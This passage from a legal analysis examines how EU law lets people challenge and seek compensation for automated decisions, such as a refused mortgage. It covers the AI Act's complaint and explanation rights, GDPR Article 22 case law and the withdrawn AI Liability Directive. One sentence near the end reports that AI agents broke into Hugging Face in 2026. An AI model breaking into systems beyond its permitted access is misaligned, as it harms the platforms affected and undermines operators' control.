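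In December 2023, negotiators agreed to keep Parliament's right to an explanation, which became Article 86, but Article 85 follows the Council's wording on complaints. The drafters had a stronger text available, so the weakness of Article 85 is unlikely to be accidental.

According to AlgoSoc's article, Article 86 entered the Act "relatively quietly" while politicians argued about banned uses and generative AI during the negotiations. BEUC did campaign for it.

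### BEUC's path from explanation to complaint

BEUC's *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (January 2026) calls for official guidelines on using the two rights together. A consumer would first ask the company for an explanation under Article 86. If the answer revealed or suggested a breach of the Act, the consumer would then complain to the authority under Article 85. BEUC argues that this would also help authorities, because the complaints they receive would contain better evidence.

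BEUC wants the explanation to cover the system's purpose, the data used and how that data led to the result, in enough detail for the consumer to spot a possible breach, such as a failure to notify them or a lack of effective human oversight. A list of factors in the score is not enough. Companies should also offer explanations without being asked, and give written reasons within a short, fixed time if they refuse a request.

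The reasoned refusal is the most useful of these proposals, because it would give the applicant something to show the authority even if the bank told her nothing else. Whether explanations will expose poor oversight is more doubtful. Article 86 entitles her to know the system's role in the procedure, which arguably includes whether the employee could overrule it, but it does not clearly cover how many files the employee had that day. A bank is also unlikely to volunteer evidence of its own breach.

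The second step would still lead to an authority that owes her very little. Authorities might also start to treat the first step as compulsory and turn away people who had not yet asked for an explanation, although Article 85 does not require this. BEUC accepts that guidelines may not be enough and says that legislators should in that case consider changing the law. They have not yet done so. The Omnibus requires the Commission to issue guidelines on the deployer's duties in Article 26, but does not require any on Article 86.

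### What applies now

Legislators postponed the oversight duties shortly before the general starting date of August 2, 2026. The Digital Omnibus, in force since July 27, 2026, moved the rules for high-risk systems to two later dates, one for the uses in Annex III and one for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices.

| Provision | Credit, hiring and benefits (Annex III) | AI in regulated products (Annex I) |
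|---|---|---|
| Article 14: design for oversight | December 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |
| Article 26: competent overseers | December 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |
| Article 27: impact assessment | December 2, 2027 | Does not apply |
| Article 85: complaints | August 2, 2026 | August 2, 2026 |
| Article 86: explanation | August 2, 2026, but see below | Does not apply |

The European Union justified the delay by saying that technical standards were late and that some countries had been slow to set up their authorities. Companies could hardly comply with standards that did not exist. According to the regulation's recitals, the changes do not reduce the level of protection. That is hard to accept, because someone whom a bank refuses during the extra 16 months will not have the protection of the delayed rules.

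The Omnibus neither amended nor postponed Article 86. The article's starting date is still August 2, 2026, as given in the *Enlightenment 4.0 Consumer manual* (2025), which Austria's social affairs ministry (Sozialministerium) published before the change. In principle, a person refused a loan today can therefore ask for an explanation under the Act.

The right in Article 86 may not apply to any decisions yet, because it covers decisions based on high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk are among those postponed. The amended Article 111 could also limit the right. If a high-risk system was on the market before the new starting date, the Act applies to the companies that supply or use it only once its design changes significantly after that date. A consumer could reply that Article 86 refers directly to the list in Annex III, and that legislators could easily have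 said so if they wanted to delay the right. The bank probably has the better argument, but the Omnibus does not settle the question.

Article 111 will matter long after 2027 because its exemption covers a whole type and model of system. A provider that lawfully sells one unit before the deadline can keep selling units of the same design afterward. If the software company had launched its scoring system in autumn 2027, the bank could have bought a copy in 2028 without taking on any of the duties described here, and the applicant would have had no right to an explanation under Article 86. Lenders tend to update their models, so many systems will eventually lose the exemption. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 in any case.

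The Omnibus weakened a duty that has applied since February 2025. Providers and deployers of any AI system had to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough to use it. They now have to take measures that support staff in learning about AI, but need not guarantee any particular level of knowledge. Until December 2027, this is the Act's only general training requirement for the employee who reviews mortgage applications.

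### Complaints and enforcement so far

No authority can fine a bank or employer for breaking Article 14 or 26, because those duties do not apply yet. So far, public bodies have been setting up channels for complaints. According to the European Commission's *Market surveillance authorities under AI Act*, governments had to name their authorities by August 2, 2025, and a country that missed the deadline risked legal action by the Commission.

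By August 2026 the AI Office had published details of its own complaints tool. According to *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems*, a report on the marketing news site PPC Land, people must give their names and contact details, identify the country concerned and describe the suspected breach in detail. Affected individuals, public interest organisations and companies can all use the tool, according to Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka. After receiving a complaint, the AI Office may open an investigation or, if the complainant agrees, pass the complaint to a national authority.

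The tool covers only systems that the AI Office supervises itself. These are mainly systems built by the same company or corporate group as their underlying general-purpose AI model, and AI within very large online platforms such as LinkedIn. A job candidate who thinks that LinkedIn's own AI has unlawfully lowered her profile's ranking can complain to the AI Office about LinkedIn. To complain about a recruiter who relied on the ranking, she has to go to a national authority. The mortgage applicant also has to take her complaint about the bank to a national authority. The AI Office supervises only those deployers that are also the system's provider or belong to the same group as the provider.

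Under Article 99, Member States must report their fines, and any related court cases, to the Commission every year. The report for 2027 is the first that could include fines for poor oversight of credit or hiring systems, and only those from the last month of that year.

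## Appeals to a human reviewer

The EU AI Act gives a rejected mortgage applicant no way to make the bank reconsider, but the GDPR, the EU's general law on personal data, sometimes does. If software alone refused her, Article 22 can entitle her to human oversight as a remedy, with a person hearing her side and reconsidering the result.

### A check before and a review after

The employee in the mortgage case checked the rating before the refusal went out. The EDPS concentrates on this kind of oversight because a person can still prevent the harm then. An appeal reviewer starts later, after the bank has refused an applicant and the applicant has objected.

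An appeal reviewer may look at the same file and rating as the employee who first handled the case, but the reviewer also has the applicant's account. Suppose the applicant's rating is low because it counts two payments missed by a previous tenant at her address. The first employee had no reason to suspect this. The applicant could spot the error quickly if someone told her which payments had counted against her.

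The reviewer is as open to automation bias as the first employee, and now has to contradict a colleague as well as a machine. To be more than a repeat of the first check, an appeal needs:

- independence, so that the employee who confirmed the refusal does not also decide the appeal
- evidence, meaning that the reviewer sees the data behind the rating and the applicant sees enough of it to answer
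- power to change the result
- a deadline that falls while a new decision is still useful
- reasons, which the applicant can take to a regulator or court if the answer is bad

A reviewer who meets all the other conditions can still achieve nothing without the power to change the outcome. In 2020 the exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise British school grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. The European Data Protection Supervisor notes that Ofqual had an external advisory group, but the group could not alter how the regulator applied the algorithm.

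### What Article 22 gives

Article 22 of the GDPR applies to decisions about a person that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. The GDPR's examples include the automatic refusal of an online credit application. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment, the Court of Justice of the EU treated the article as a prohibition in principle, so an organisation can break it even if nobody objects.

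An organisation may decide by machine alone only if this is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. A bank that relies on the contract or on consent must at least let the applicant obtain human intervention, give her point of view and contest the decision. The Court of Justice of the EU requires a national law that authorises automated decisions to guarantee the same rights.

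These rights meet some of the conditions for a real appeal. Under Article 12 of the GDPR, the bank generally has one month to tell the applicant what it has done about her request, and it can extend this by two months if the request is complex. This deadline is better than anything in the AI guidelines, though three months is a long time for a seller to wait. Independence is the weakest point, because Article 22 requires only human intervention "on the part of the controller", here the bank, and does not rule out having the employee who confirmed the first refusal review the case again.

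If the bank turns her down again, she can complain to the data protection authority. A court can then fully review the authority's decision, as the Court of Justice of the EU confirmed. The AI Act provides no comparable right for someone who complains under Article 85.

### When the score is the decision

The SCHUFA case began with a German loan applicant whom the court papers call OQ. A lender refused her a loan after SCHUFA, a credit agency, supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and told it to erase some entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA gave her her score and a broad outline of its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its business customers made the actual decisions.

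This left OQ with nobody to question. SCHUFA knew how it had calculated the score but said it had not made a decision. The lender had made the decision to refuse, but a lender in that position generally does not know how the agency calculates its scores. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would have had no duty under these rules to explain the score.

The Court of Justice of the EU closed this gap in December 2023, five years after OQ first complained to Hesse's data protection authority. It held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to grant a loan. The agency that produces the score then needs one of the three exceptions and must provide the safeguards that go with it.

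Whether the ruling covers a score depends on how lenders use it. According to the constitutional law blog Verfassungsblog (2023), the Court relied on the German judges' finding that lenders almost always refused applicants with low scores. A score that a lender often disregards may fall outside the ruling and still do harm, as the experiment by Gaudeul and colleagues suggests.

It is also unclear how far the judgment helps the mortgage applicant, whose bank bought the scoring software and runs it in-house. She could argue that the rating was the decision because it settled the matter, whatever the employee did afterwards. The bank could reply that the Court was dealing with three parties and a gap between the organisation that produced the score and the one that acted on it, whereas the bank did both. Her argument would be stronger if the software company ran the system on its own computers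 and sent the bank a finished score.

### How a token check can remove the right

Suppose two banks use the same scoring software. At the first, the software refuses applicants with no employee involved, so they can demand a human review. At the second, an employee clicks "confirm" on every refusal, so the bank can argue that Article 22 does not apply because its decisions are not "solely" automated.

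The safeguard leaves applicants at the second bank worse off, because they get a worthless check before the decision and lose the right to a proper one afterwards. The bank also saves money, since having someone click through a decision costs less than hearing an appeal.

*Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) quotes 2017 guidelines from European data protection authorities, which require human involvement to be meaningful and "not a token review". On that reading, neither the click at the second bank nor the powerless employee in the mortgage case would take the decision outside Article 22.

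The applicant still has to establish those facts. Her letter may say only that "our lending team considered your application". She cannot see how long the employee spent on her file or whether the employee was allowed to disagree. The GDPR guarantees people information about the logic of an automated decision only when Article 22 covers that decision. She may therefore need the information to prove that she is entitled to it. One option is to complain to the data protection authority, which can question the bank.

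A harder case is an employee who has the time and authority to disagree but almost never does. In 2017 Durham Constabulary, an English police force, introduced a tool that rated suspects' risk of reoffending. Officers had the final say on whether to charge a suspect or offer rehabilitation, but the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) reports that they frequently followed the tool. On its own, an agreement rate of 98% could mean either that the tool is good or that nobody is really checking it.

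The EDPS suggests that an organisation should presume a system is deciding by itself when people rely heavily on its recommendations. It offers this as advice on designing oversight and says it is not interpreting the law. If courts adopted the same presumption, the second bank would have to prove that its employee had really reviewed the application.

### The Uber decisions

Uber's automated decisions had no human check at all. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined the company €824,990,000 for unlawful automated decisions and for telling drivers too little about them, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. Gore-Langton (2026) reports in *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers' rights* that this is the second-largest GDPR fine ever.

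The investigation followed complaints from 171 French drivers and covered 2018 to 2022. Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026) reports that software could suspend drivers for suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and that persistently low ratings could lead to permanent deactivation. The authority's deputy chair, Monique Verdier, said a human should have reviewed these decisions first.

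Rijo (2026) reports in *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* that Uber has appealed. The case was relatively simple in one respect, because the authority found no human review at all and so did not have to judge the quality of one.

An earlier Dutch case did depend on the quality of the human review. Uber said that its staff had looked at several drivers' cases before deactivating their accounts for fraud. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that this involvement was little more than symbolic and treated the deactivations as automated decisions. A court can therefore examine whether a human review was more than a token check, at least when the people affected can afford to bring the case.

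The fine came too late to work as an appeal. A driver who lost access to the app in 2018 waited eight years for the finding, and a fine does not restore accounts or lost earnings. A reviewer who could reopen an account within a week would have helped most drivers more.

### An explanation good enough to argue with

An appeal is of little use to someone who does not know what to dispute. In Austria, a mobile phone company refused a customer, known as CK, a €10-a-month contract after an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria rated her a poor credit risk. When CK asked about the assessment, Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had weighted certain social and demographic data equally, and gave her a score that suggested very good credit.

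CK therefore had an explanation that contradicted the refusal. In 2019 an Austrian court ruled that Dun & Bradstreet had told her too little, but the City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided that the company had done enough. CK sued again, and the new court referred the case to the Court of Justice.

The Court of Justice of the EU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025) states that the explanation must enable the person to understand and challenge the decision. The company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data. It cannot just provide a mathematical formula or list every step of the calculation, because neither would be intelligible. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell the person how far different personal data would have changed the result.

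The mortgage applicant, for example, might be told that "with no missed payments in the last two years, you would have been approved". That would lead her to the previous tenant's debts. The explanation would help less if the data were correct but the system gave them unreasonable weight, since she would learn why she was rejected but not why that factor should matter. A different part of the same article gives her the right to check the underlying data, so she should ask for the data as well as the explanation.

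The Court also limited the trade secrets argument that SCHUFA and Dun & Bradstreet had used. A company that wants to withhold information has to give it to the authority or court, which then weighs the company's interest against the applicant's. National law cannot replace this weighing with a general rule against disclosing trade secrets. Rijo reports that in May 2025 an Austrian court applied the judgment and gave a credit agency four weeks to provide a proper explanation.

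People often need an explanation before they can claim compensation or take legal action, according to *Enlightenment 4.0* (Hospes, Müller and colleagues, 2025), a report for Austria's social affairs ministry on the AI Act's right to an explanation.

### Plans to change Article 22

The European Commission has proposed rewriting Article 22 in a second Digital Omnibus, which covers data protection and is separate from the one that delayed the AI Act. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objects that the proposal would turn a prohibition with limited exceptions into a permission with conditions.

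National governments objected. The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), a note on a compromise text from April, keeps the prohibition but uses a recital to loosen the exception for contracts. A bank using this exception would not have to show that only a machine could have made the decision, so the availability of loan officers would no longer be an argument that automation was unnecessary.

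Some applicants might benefit if banks felt safe relying on the contract exception, because it comes with a right to human review. Banks would have less reason to employ someone to click "confirm", and applicants could appeal against an openly automated refusal. But banks could also automate more decisions, so the benefit depends on how good the appeals are.

None of this is law yet. The Council of the EU announced its negotiating position on the whole package on October 21, 2026 (*Digital rulebook*, 2026). It will next negotiate with the European Parliament, according to White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. Until the two agree, the existing Article 22 applies.

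### Appeal rules outside the EU

The United Kingdom has already relaxed its prohibition on making significant decisions by machine. On February 5, 2026, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK's version of the GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D. Rijo explains that organisations may now make such decisions if they provide safeguards, with stricter rules for sensitive data such as health records. The safeguards include telling people about the decision, letting them comment on it, and giving them a way to obtain human intervention and contest the result.

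The British rules make it clearer than the EU's do that a token human check does not exempt an organisation from the safeguards. They define a solely automated decision as one without "meaningful human involvement". Ministers can make regulations on what counts as meaningful, which could strengthen or weaken this definition. British applicants have lost some protection against automated refusals but may find it easier to appeal against them.

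Under California rules that apply from January 1, 2027, a person counts as involved in a decision only if they know how to interpret the system's output, consider it along with other relevant information and have authority to change the result. A business must generally let people opt out of automated decisions about matters such as jobs and housing, unless it offers an appeal to a human reviewer who has the power to overturn the decision. But California's privacy law largely exempts data that federal financial privacy law covers, so these rules may do little for a mortgage applicant.

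Colorado's 2024 AI law would have given people an appeal with human review where such review was "technically feasible". The legislature replaced the law before it took effect, so it is unknown how many appeals that condition would have excluded.

Rules for public agencies often build on existing appeal processes. Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making requires federal departments to tell people what recourse they have against an automated decision. A person must also make the final decision in high-impact cases. The directive gives most claimants better information about existing routes but doesn't create a new body to hear appeals. Canada also keeps a public register of federal AI systems, but according to a study cited by Gaikwad and colleagues, the register makes these systems visible but not contestable.

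In the United States, memorandum M-25-21 of April 2025 requires federal agencies to give people affected by high-impact AI timely human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate. Unlike the policy it replaced, it does not require agencies to notify those people, so a veteran whose claim an AI system has marked as doubtful may not know to ask for a review.

The broadest text is the AI convention of the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member countries. Article 14 requires states to provide accessible and effective remedies for human rights violations caused by AI. People must have enough information to contest decisions that a system made or "substantially informed", and be able to complain to a competent authority. Article 15 adds procedural safeguards for people whose human rights a system significantly affects.

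The phrase "substantially informed" covers a refusal that an employee confirmed, which avoids the gap in Article 22. But each state decides what remedy to provide under the convention. The convention comes into force only after five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe members, have ratified it, and it had not reached that number by the end of 2025. Even then it would bind governments, so an applicant would normally need a national law to challenge her bank.

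### How often appeals change the result

There appears to be no public count of how many Article 22 reviews end in a new decision. The best large dataset on appeals comes from the EU's Digital Services Act. When a platform removes a post or suspends an account, the user can complain to the platform free of charge, and the platform may not decide the complaint by automated means alone. The user can also go to an independent dispute body that a national regulator has certified.

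| Condition | GDPR, Article 22 | Complaint to a platform | Independent dispute body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | No, the organisation reviews its own decision | No, the platform reviews its own decision | Yes |
| Evidence | Explanation of the logic, plus the person's own data | Reasons for the original decision | Material from both sides |
| Power | Person can contest the decision | Platform must reverse a wrong decision | Decision does not bind the platform |
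| Deadline | One month, extendable by two | "Timely", with no fixed limit | 90 days, or up to 180 in complex cases |
| Reasons | A recital calls for an explanation | Required | The body gives both sides its decision |

According to the European Commission, users have challenged about 165 million platform decisions through internal complaints since 2024. The platforms reversed almost 50 million of them, or 30%. In the first half of 2025, dispute bodies reviewed more than 1,800 disputes about content on Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed.

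These figures show that organisations can run human review on a very large scale, and that it corrects many first decisions. The 30% reversal rate cannot be applied to all platform decisions, because people complain about only some of the billions made each year, and are more likely to complain if they think they have a good case. A rejected complaint is not always evidence that the platform was right, because the platform itself judged the complaint.

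The 52% figure calls for even more caution, because very few users go as far as a dispute body and those who do may have unusually strong cases. Some users also win without a decision on the merits. Appeals Centre Europe, one of the certified bodies, has decided in the user's favour by default when a platform failed to hand over the disputed content.

Applying the 30% figure to mortgages would be a mistake. A reviewer can check a deleted post against the platform's rules, but can't tell from a loan application whether the applicant would have repaid. The figure also doesn't measure errors by AI, because a person may have made the first decision about the post. Restoring a post gives the user back most of what they lost, whereas an applicant whose mortgage is approved three months late may already have lost the house.

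The success rate of appeals can vary widely. It was high in Medicare Advantage, an American scheme in which private insurers cover older people. KFF, a health policy research organisation, found that in 2023 patients and doctors appealed against fewer than 12% of the insurers' refusals to approve treatment in advance, and more than 80% of those appeals succeeded at least in part. Not all the refusals involved software, but the high success rate shows that a small number of appeals is not proof that decisions are accurate.

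Low appeal rates matter most when a system makes the same mistake many times. The students graded by Ofqual's algorithm could have appealed one by one, and those with confident parents or well-organised schools would probably have done best. Instead, the British government abandoned the algorithm within a week of the A-level results and let students use the grades their teachers had estimated, without having to complain.

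## Compensation through the courts when oversight fails

By the time a reviewer or regulator agrees that the bank made a mistake, the house the mortgage applicant wanted may have been sold to someone else. Compensation could still help her, but if the bank does not offer it, she has to sue. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a law that would have made such claims easier and counted a failure to allow human oversight as a ground for them, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025.

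### What a claimant must prove

Without that law, the applicant would probably have to rely on negligence, the usual claim when carelessness causes harm outside a contract. Irish and English courts divide it into four elements, and other European countries have broadly similar requirements.

The first is that the bank must have owed her a duty of care. A driver plainly owes one to a pedestrian. Courts are more cautious about finding that a lender owes one to an applicant it turned down, especially when the loss is purely financial, and even more cautious about a software company that did not know of her.

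Breach should be easier to prove. The bank gave the employee who oversaw the scores no authority to reject one, so it failed to meet at least one of Silva Urdaneta's four conditions of effective control.

To prove causation, the applicant must show that a properly equipped employee would have prevented the refusal. Irish and English courts generally require proof that this is more likely than not. If the previous tenant's missed payments lowered the rating, the bank could reply that a careful employee would have had no reason to suspect the mistake. It could also cite the mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which even very experienced radiologists misread most of the images that the AI had misread. If loan officers did no better than those radiologists, a competent one would probably have confirmed the refusal too, so evidence that oversight works badly can help a bank that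 neglected it.

Some legal systems soften this result by compensating people for a lost chance. If a careful review would have had a 40% chance of catching the error and the applicant lost €30,000, she might recover €12,000.

The last element is damage. She would have to put a figure on her loss, such as the extra cost of a comparable house and her wasted fees, and show that the law compensates losses of that kind.

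### Why AI makes this harder

In the explanation attached to its 2022 proposal, the European Commission accepted that AI can make proof excessively difficult or even impossible. A claimant may have to show that a particular input, for which the defendant was responsible, led to a particular output. If the applicant suspects that the software company trained its system on poor data, she would have to show that the data affected her rating. To do that, she would need access to the system and an expert to examine it, which could cost more than her claim is worth.

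She also has to choose a defendant. The bank might blame the software company, which might blame the credit register that supplied the data or the consultants who set the cut-off score. If she sues the wrong one, she may lose and have to pay its legal costs.

Human oversight further complicates a claim. In *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability*, a study for the European Parliament's Legal Affairs Committee, Bertolini (2025) observes that when people and machines share a task, working out what caused the damage becomes costly. The applicant also has to explain the employee's decision to confirm.

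### The AI Liability Directive

The Commission proposed the AI Liability Directive in September 2022 to give people harmed by AI the same protection as people harmed in other ways. The proposal changed only the rules on evidence and proof, and left each country to decide what counted as fault and which losses a claimant could recover. It could also have applied to claims against public authorities, including claims by people whose benefits an agency had wrongly stopped.

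Article 3 dealt with evidence about high-risk systems. The AI Act requires companies to keep logs and documentation but gives an injured person no right to see them in order to sue. Under Article 3, the applicant could have obtained them as follows:

1. She asks the bank or the software company for the relevant evidence.
2. If it refuses, she asks a court to order disclosure, presenting enough facts to make her claim plausible.
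3. The court orders only what is necessary and proportionate, and can protect trade secrets.
4. If a company she is suing ignores the order, the court presumes that it broke the duty the evidence was meant to prove. The company can try to rebut this.

She could have taken the first three steps before suing anyone, which would have helped her choose the right defendant. But a company that refused her private request would have risked nothing until a court ordered disclosure. Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025), by the legal scholar Cristina Frattone, notes that even showing a plausible claim might overwhelm some claimants.

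Article 4 dealt with causation. A court would have presumed that the defendant's fault led to the system's output if three conditions were met:

- the defendant broke a duty directly intended to protect against the damage that occurred
- the breach was reasonably likely to have influenced the output
- the output caused the damage

The applicant would have had to prove the breach, unless the court presumed it under Article 3, and to prove that the output caused her damage.

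Article 4 listed the breaches that counted for providers of high-risk systems: poor training data, inadequate transparency, a design that did not allow effective human oversight, inadequate accuracy or security, and failure to correct a system that broke the rules. A software company that built no override function would therefore have been at fault for the purposes of a compensation claim as well as a regulator's fine.

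The list for deployers instead covered failure to follow the instructions for use, including those on monitoring, and use of irrelevant input data. In July 2024 the Commission updated the proposal to match the final AI Act. That version, in a document from the Council of the EU, listed failure to monitor or suspend a system separately. Neither version listed the duty the bank broke, which was to appoint overseers with enough competence and authority.

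The applicant would have had two ways around this omission. First, if the software company's instructions told the bank to let employees reject scores, the bank would have broken a listed duty by ignoring them. Second, the list of deployers' duties was open-ended. A recital allowed claimants to rely on other duties of care in EU or national law, which could have included the duty to appoint competent overseers.

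### The refused loan under the proposal

Even with a breach established, the second condition would have been a serious obstacle. The presumption connected the defendant's fault to the system's output. In the mortgage case the output is the rating, which the system produced before the employee opened the file. An employee with more authority could have changed the bank's decision, but not the rating. On a literal reading, poor oversight of a finished rating therefore did not trigger the presumption.

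The presumption makes more sense for a system that people supervise while it runs. If a design fault in the controls stops a safety driver from taking over a self-driving car, the fault plainly affects what the car does next. In cases about credit, hiring and benefits, a claimant would probably have done better to allege poor data. For example, if a system confuses people who have lived at the same address, that confusion may well have caused a wrong rating.

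Recital 15 created another difficulty because it said the directive did not need to cover damage caused by a human assessment when the AI system had only supplied information or advice. The Commission reasoned that a claimant could then trace the damage to a person's act, so causation would be no harder to prove than in a case without AI. The bank could have argued that its employee made the decision and the rating was only advice.

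A token human check could have taken the applicant outside the rules designed to help her, as with the word "solely" in Article 22 of the GDPR. Verfassungsblog suggests that courts might have avoided this by following the SCHUFA judgment and asking whether the system's recommendation had substantially shaped the human assessment. That argument would fit the mortgage case, because the employee could not disagree. It would be weaker where an employee had the time and authority to disagree but trusted the rating anyway, even though automation bias is most likely to go unnoticed in that situation.

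If the applicant overcame all this, the bank could still have shown that its fault could not have caused the damage, or that she had reasonable access to the evidence and expertise needed to prove the link herself. National law would then have decided whether she could recover damages for the lost house purchase.

The proposal would have helped her most in obtaining evidence. Its disclosure rule could have revealed the employee's workload, the instructions for use and the source of the missed payments. But the proposal offered a much narrower route to compensation for failed oversight than the list in Article 4 suggests.

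### Withdrawal and renewed calls

On February 11, 2025, the Commission announced that it planned to withdraw the proposal because it saw "no foreseeable agreement". The announcement followed an AI summit in Paris where US Vice President JD Vance criticised European regulation. Frattone thinks American opposition may have influenced the Commission but notes that the proposal was already in trouble.

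According to the European Parliament's official timeline, *AI liability directive*, the Parliament's Internal Market Committee called the proposed directive premature and unnecessary in May 2025 and asked for its rejection. The Commission formally withdrew the proposal on October 6, 2025.

The Parliament could have challenged the withdrawal in the Court of Justice, but its Legal Affairs Committee voted against doing so on December 3, 2025 (Digital Policy Alert, *European Parliament’s Legal Affairs Committee rejected proposal for legal action*). The majority was overwhelming, but it does not measure support for liability rules. *Withdrawal of AI liability proposal won't face challenge by EU lawmakers* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that progressive members gave up the challenge to avoid harming their case in another lawsuit.

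Incidents involving AI agents renewed interest in compensation. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) interviewed Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI governance. Uuk said several members of the European Parliament believed these incidents had exposed gaps in the law that leave people and businesses without full protection when a company's experiments cause harm.

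On October 22, 2026, the Parliament debated the directive's withdrawal. Soares (2026) reports in *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad* that Commissioner Jozef Síkela defended it. He said that the Commission had supported the directive but national governments were very reluctant, and that the AI Act and the revised Product Liability Directive already covered some aspects of liability.

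Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Socialist, called the withdrawal "a big mistake" and asked for the directive back. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, compared AI companies to the maker of a phone charger that explodes in someone's house. But the Swedish centre-right member Arba Kokalari argued that the AI Act already gave the EU a full rulebook, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*. The German conservative Axel Voss, who had led the Parliament's work on the directive, wanted liability requirements in an international inspection regime, so the division was not entirely between left and right.

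Brando Benifei, one of the Parliament's lead negotiators on the AI Act, said in an interview that fines can punish a breach without compensating the victim. Kokalari does not answer this point. Síkela's answer is better because the Product Liability Directive does provide compensation, but the directive covers the exploding charger van Sparrentak mentioned far more clearly than a refused loan.

### Software as a defective product

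The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces product liability rules from 1985. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after December 8, 2026. The original date, given in the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*, was December 9, but the EU corrected it in May 2026. Member States must amend their own laws to comply.

The directive lets a person claim compensation from a manufacturer without proving carelessness. The claimant must prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage, and that the defect caused it. A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The definition of a product now expressly includes software, and courts must consider the effect of a product's ability to keep learning after it is sold.

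Several tools resemble those in the withdrawn proposal. Once a claimant has made a plausible case, the defendant must disclose relevant evidence, subject to limits that protect trade secrets. If the defendant does not, the court presumes that the product is defective. The court also presumes a defect if the product breaks a mandatory safety rule intended to prevent the kind of harm that occurred, or if it obviously malfunctions in ordinary use.

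If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a court can presume a defect, or its causal link to the damage, once the claimant shows that it is likely. The defendant can rebut these presumptions.

The directive covers all six questions for a redress rule, which none of the seven AI guidelines does. It specifies who can claim, against whom and in which courts, what they must prove, and what remedy they can get. Claimants have three years from when they know, or should know, about the damage, the defect and the company responsible, with a general cut-off after ten years.

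### Why the borrower probably gains nothing

The directive compensates people only for certain types of damage:

- death and personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm
- damage to property, apart from the defective product itself and property used only for professional purposes
- destruction or corruption of data not used for professional purposes

A wrongly refused mortgage falls into none of these categories. The applicant lost an opportunity and some money, but nothing she owned was damaged. Verfassungsblog describes the excluded categories as pure financial loss and infringements of personality rights. Unsuccessful job candidates and people whose benefits stopped because of a wrong risk score face the same obstacle.

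If the refusal caused a diagnosed depressive illness, the applicant could claim for personal injury. The directive would then cover financial losses from the illness, such as missed work, but not the loss of the house, which resulted from the refusal itself. She would also have to persuade a court that the scoring system was unsafe, a term that doesn't naturally describe software that misjudges credit.

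The bank is usually the wrong defendant as well, because product liability falls mainly on manufacturers and importers. A bank that developed its own scoring software would count as a manufacturer, and so could one that substantially modified another company's. Otherwise she would have to sue the software company.

AI agents that handle money raise the same issue. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), an article in the French trade press, explains that a company selling an agent under its own brand will be liable without fault for harm to people, but not for lost money. It adds that JPMorgan leaves customers to bear the losses an agent causes.

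The applicant has a better chance of compensation under the GDPR, which the directive does not affect. Article 82 of the GDPR entitles people to compensation for damage, including financial loss, caused by a breach of that law. If the bank recorded someone else's missed payments under her name, she could argue that it broke its duty to keep accurate data. She would also have to show that the inaccurate data led the bank to refuse the loan. If the data were correct but the software gave them too much weight, she would have to prove a different breach.

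Product liability could compensate people who are physically injured because a product was not designed for oversight, even though the directive does not mention human oversight. Suppose a hospital's diagnostic software gives doctors no practical way to reject its output, and a patient is injured after a wrong diagnosis. Once the AI Act's oversight rules apply to medical devices in August 2028, the patient could argue that the court should presume a defect because the software broke a mandatory safety requirement. The doctor's mistake would not reduce what the manufacturer owed, because the directive does not reduce a manufacturer's liability when a third party also contributed to the harm.

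### Claims by groups

Customers who each lose too little to sue alone may be able to rely on a group claim. The Representative Actions Directive of 2020 requires EU countries to let approved organisations, such as consumer associations, sue on behalf of consumers. These organisations can ask a court to stop a practice and, where the law provides for compensation, to order payment.

The withdrawn AI Liability Directive would have been added to the laws that these organisations can enforce. Those laws already include the AI Act and the GDPR, so a consumer association could ask a court to stop a bank from using overseers who have no power. To obtain money for the bank's customers, the association would still need a law that entitles them to compensation, because the collective procedure does not create that right.

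The procedure is also limited to consumers. It would cover borrowers, but generally not job candidates suing an employer or people claiming benefits from a public agency, who would have to rely on national procedures for group claims.

### Who has to answer in court

Some courts have readily held companies responsible for their AI. *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) describes a 2024 Canadian tribunal case in which Air Canada had refused to honour a discount its chatbot promised a customer. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. The tribunal decided that the airline was as responsible for its chatbot as for the rest of its website.

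In June 2026 a German court held Google liable for its AI-generated search summaries. Google argued that users could check the answers and knew not to trust AI blindly. The court rejected this and described the summaries as "above all an expression of Google's business activities". Google was in effect asking readers to oversee its summaries, and the ruling prevents it from passing responsibility to them. If other courts follow the ruling, people who never used the product could benefit. The Canadian fiddler Ashley MacIsaac, for example, is suing Google in Ontario because a summary falsely identified him as a sex offender.

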